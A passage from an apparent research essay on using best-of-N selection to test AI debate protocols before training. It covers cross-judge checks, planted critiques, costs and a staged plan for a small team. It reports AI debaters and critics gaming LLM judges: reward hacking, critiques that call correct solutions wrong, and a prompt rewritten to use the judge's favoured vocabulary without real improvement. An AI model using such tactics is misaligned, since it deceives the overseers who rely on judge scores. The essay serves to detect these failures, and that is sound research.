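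A second judge can score the selected arguments without any new debates, much as GPT-4o re-judged Arnesen and colleagues' trained models. A score that rises with N only under the first judge is a warning sign. The test also works on tasks without known answers, such as literature reviews.

Even without hacking, the second judge's scores will usually rise less because the first judge's scores partly reflect luck, so the right comparison is with fresh votes from the first judge. The two judges may also share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that agreement within a panel of judges is not evidence of quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

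Measuring the work directly is better than getting another opinion on it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which an optimizer rewrote a model's prompt to use vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

Researchers can also change the judge to see how much a result depends on it. Elasky and colleagues gave the same 976 code debates to a larger Qwen judge and found that debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge was much better than the original at evaluating a lone proposer, but about equally good when there was a critic. Their code release includes the saved outputs of each round, so other teams can try new judges by generating only the verdicts.

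### Can a new judge resist trained debaters?

Researchers who cannot train debaters can still use speeches from someone else's training run. Wells and colleagues published debates on 20 randomly chosen questions at six points in training, including critiques that call correct solutions wrong. Researchers can give these debates to a newer judge and count how many correct solutions it rejects. They can also delete the critic's closing statement to see whether the verdict changes.

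If the same critiques mislead the new judge, the weakness isn't peculiar to the original judge. If they don't, the new judge can handle tactics that the critic learned against a different judge, but a critic trained against the new judge might find others that work. The sample is also small. If 16 of the 20 solutions at one checkpoint were correct and the judge rejected 2 of those 16, the true rejection rate for correct solutions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 38%.

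A team can also put several of these speeches into a prompted critic's instructions as examples to imitate. Tactics that are rare in the original model then appear often enough to be selected, but only if they have already emerged in someone's training run.

### What a failure or a pass means

Arcadia Alignment claims that success under inference-time optimization is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with the same protocol and task. On this view, inference-time tests can rule out a protocol but can't show that it will work with reinforcement learning.

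The researchers anticipate the objection that best-of-N uses about as many samples as a single training step, and nobody trains for only one step. They answer that selection shows the direction of optimization directly, whereas one weight update would barely change the win rate. This is a reasonable defence of using selection to detect early problems.

It is clear that passing isn't sufficient, since selection can miss rare tactics and habits that spread from one question to the next.

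A protocol with a critic could fail a selection test and still work when the critic is trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, but a critic trained alongside the proposer helped. This is indirect evidence, because the frozen critics failed during training rather than under selection. But a similar critic might well have failed a selection test too, and a team that treated that result as final would have abandoned a protocol that worked.

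Training the debaters cannot improve a judge whose weights are fixed. When a protocol fails under selection, the team should find out whether the critic or the judge is responsible. It can do this by adding a correct, specific critique to each wrong solution that the judge accepted. If the judge now rejects these solutions, the critic had not supplied the evidence, and training might teach it to. If the judge still accepts them, a better critic will probably not help. A failure under selection is a stronger warning for a protocol without a critic, because there is no opponent for training to improve.

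As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all candidate protocols would work in training, and that 80% of those pass the selection test, along with 50% of the ones that wouldn't work. A pass should then raise a team's estimate of the chance that a protocol works from 50% to 62%, and a failure should lower it to 29%. If only protocols that pass the test could work in training, a failure would lower it to zero.

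### Sampling can cost more than training

Arcadia Alignment's 52,500 debater calls per question cost roughly $500. At that rate, the 28 main questions would cost about $14,000. The open-weight judge added about $3 per question.

Wells and colleagues' training runs cost about $250 for 100 steps, or half a cent per debate. Each step used about 5 million input tokens at $0.12 per million, 2 million generated tokens at $0.30 and 4 million training tokens at $0.36. One question in the selection experiment cost as much as two complete training runs.

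The comparison understates the cost of training, because Wells and colleagues used a much smaller model and limited each piece of writing to 768 tokens. Longer reasoning or a larger model could easily make a training run ten times more expensive. Selection can also be far cheaper than it was for Arcadia Alignment, since about 95% of the calls were for rebuttals. Without rebuttals, twenty solutions with five critiques each take 120 calls, which cost a little over a dollar per question.

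The main advantage of sampling is that it works with commercial models that outsiders can't train. Those models may differ greatly from a 30-billion-parameter model in how well they find a subtle error as critics, or follow the explanation of it as judges. Sampling also doesn't require researchers to choose a learning rate or other training settings, and a poor choice can make a good protocol look bad.

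### A plan for a small team

Suppose a team wants to know whether a prompted critic protects a weak judge from being misled by a strong commercial model on programming problems. The team can only exchange text with the models, and each problem comes with tests that show whether a program is correct.

1. Screen about 1,000 problems with eight attempts each, and keep 350 that the model solves sometimes but no more than 60% of the time. Discard these attempts, because some problems will have qualified by luck.
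2. Use 50 problems to write the prompts, spending equal effort on the versions with and without a critic. Then fix the prompts and write down predictions.
3. On the first 100 of the remaining 300 problems, sample 20 solutions each and five critiques of each solution. Collect 40 verdicts on each solution alone and eight with each critique, so that both conditions have 40 votes. Use half of the votes for selection and half to measure the win rate.
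4. Calculate A with and without the critic. Stop if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 60% in both conditions.
5. Otherwise, repeat the sampling on the other 200 problems. Compare accuracy with and without the critic from best-of-1 to best-of-10, and don't look at this comparison before all 300 are finished.
6. Have a judge from another model family score the same solutions and critiques.
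7. Plant 50 true critiques and 50 false ones. For a true critique, the tests supply an input on which the program fails.

The early stop saves money when the judge adds little. It cannot make a false success more likely, because the team never stops early to declare success. The 60% threshold is a judgment call, and the team should set it before seeing any results.

If the critic's effect on accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 across problems, 300 problems give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.5 points. With 100 problems, the difference would have to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection. The first 100 problems will show whether 0.4 was a reasonable guess.

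The plan takes about 50,000 debater calls, which would cost just under $500 at the price per call above. It also needs 480,000 verdicts from the main judge, which would cost about $190 at Wells and colleagues' token prices if each verdict used 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The second judge and the planted critiques would add a little more.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The team stops after 100 problems | This judge gives this model little useful reward on this task, with or without the prompted critic |
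| Accuracy falls without the critic and rises with it | The critic corrects the judge's errors under mild selection, so the protocol deserves a training run |
| Accuracy falls in both conditions, but true critiques change the verdict | The prompted critic is too weak, and training it might help |
| Accuracy falls in both conditions, and true critiques change nothing | The judge is the problem, and training debaters against it will probably fail |
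| Accuracy rises equally in both conditions | The judge withstands best-of-10 without help, and the critic's value remains unknown |
| The judge accepts false critiques as often as true ones | A critic trained against this judge would probably learn to bluff, even if accuracy rises under selection |
| Only the first judge's scores rise with N | Selection has found arguments that appeal to that judge in particular |

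If the critic helps, the team could spend about $1,500 more on six training runs with an open-weight model, three with a frozen critic and three without one. It should first repeat the selection test on that model, so that a different result in training can't be due to the change of model.
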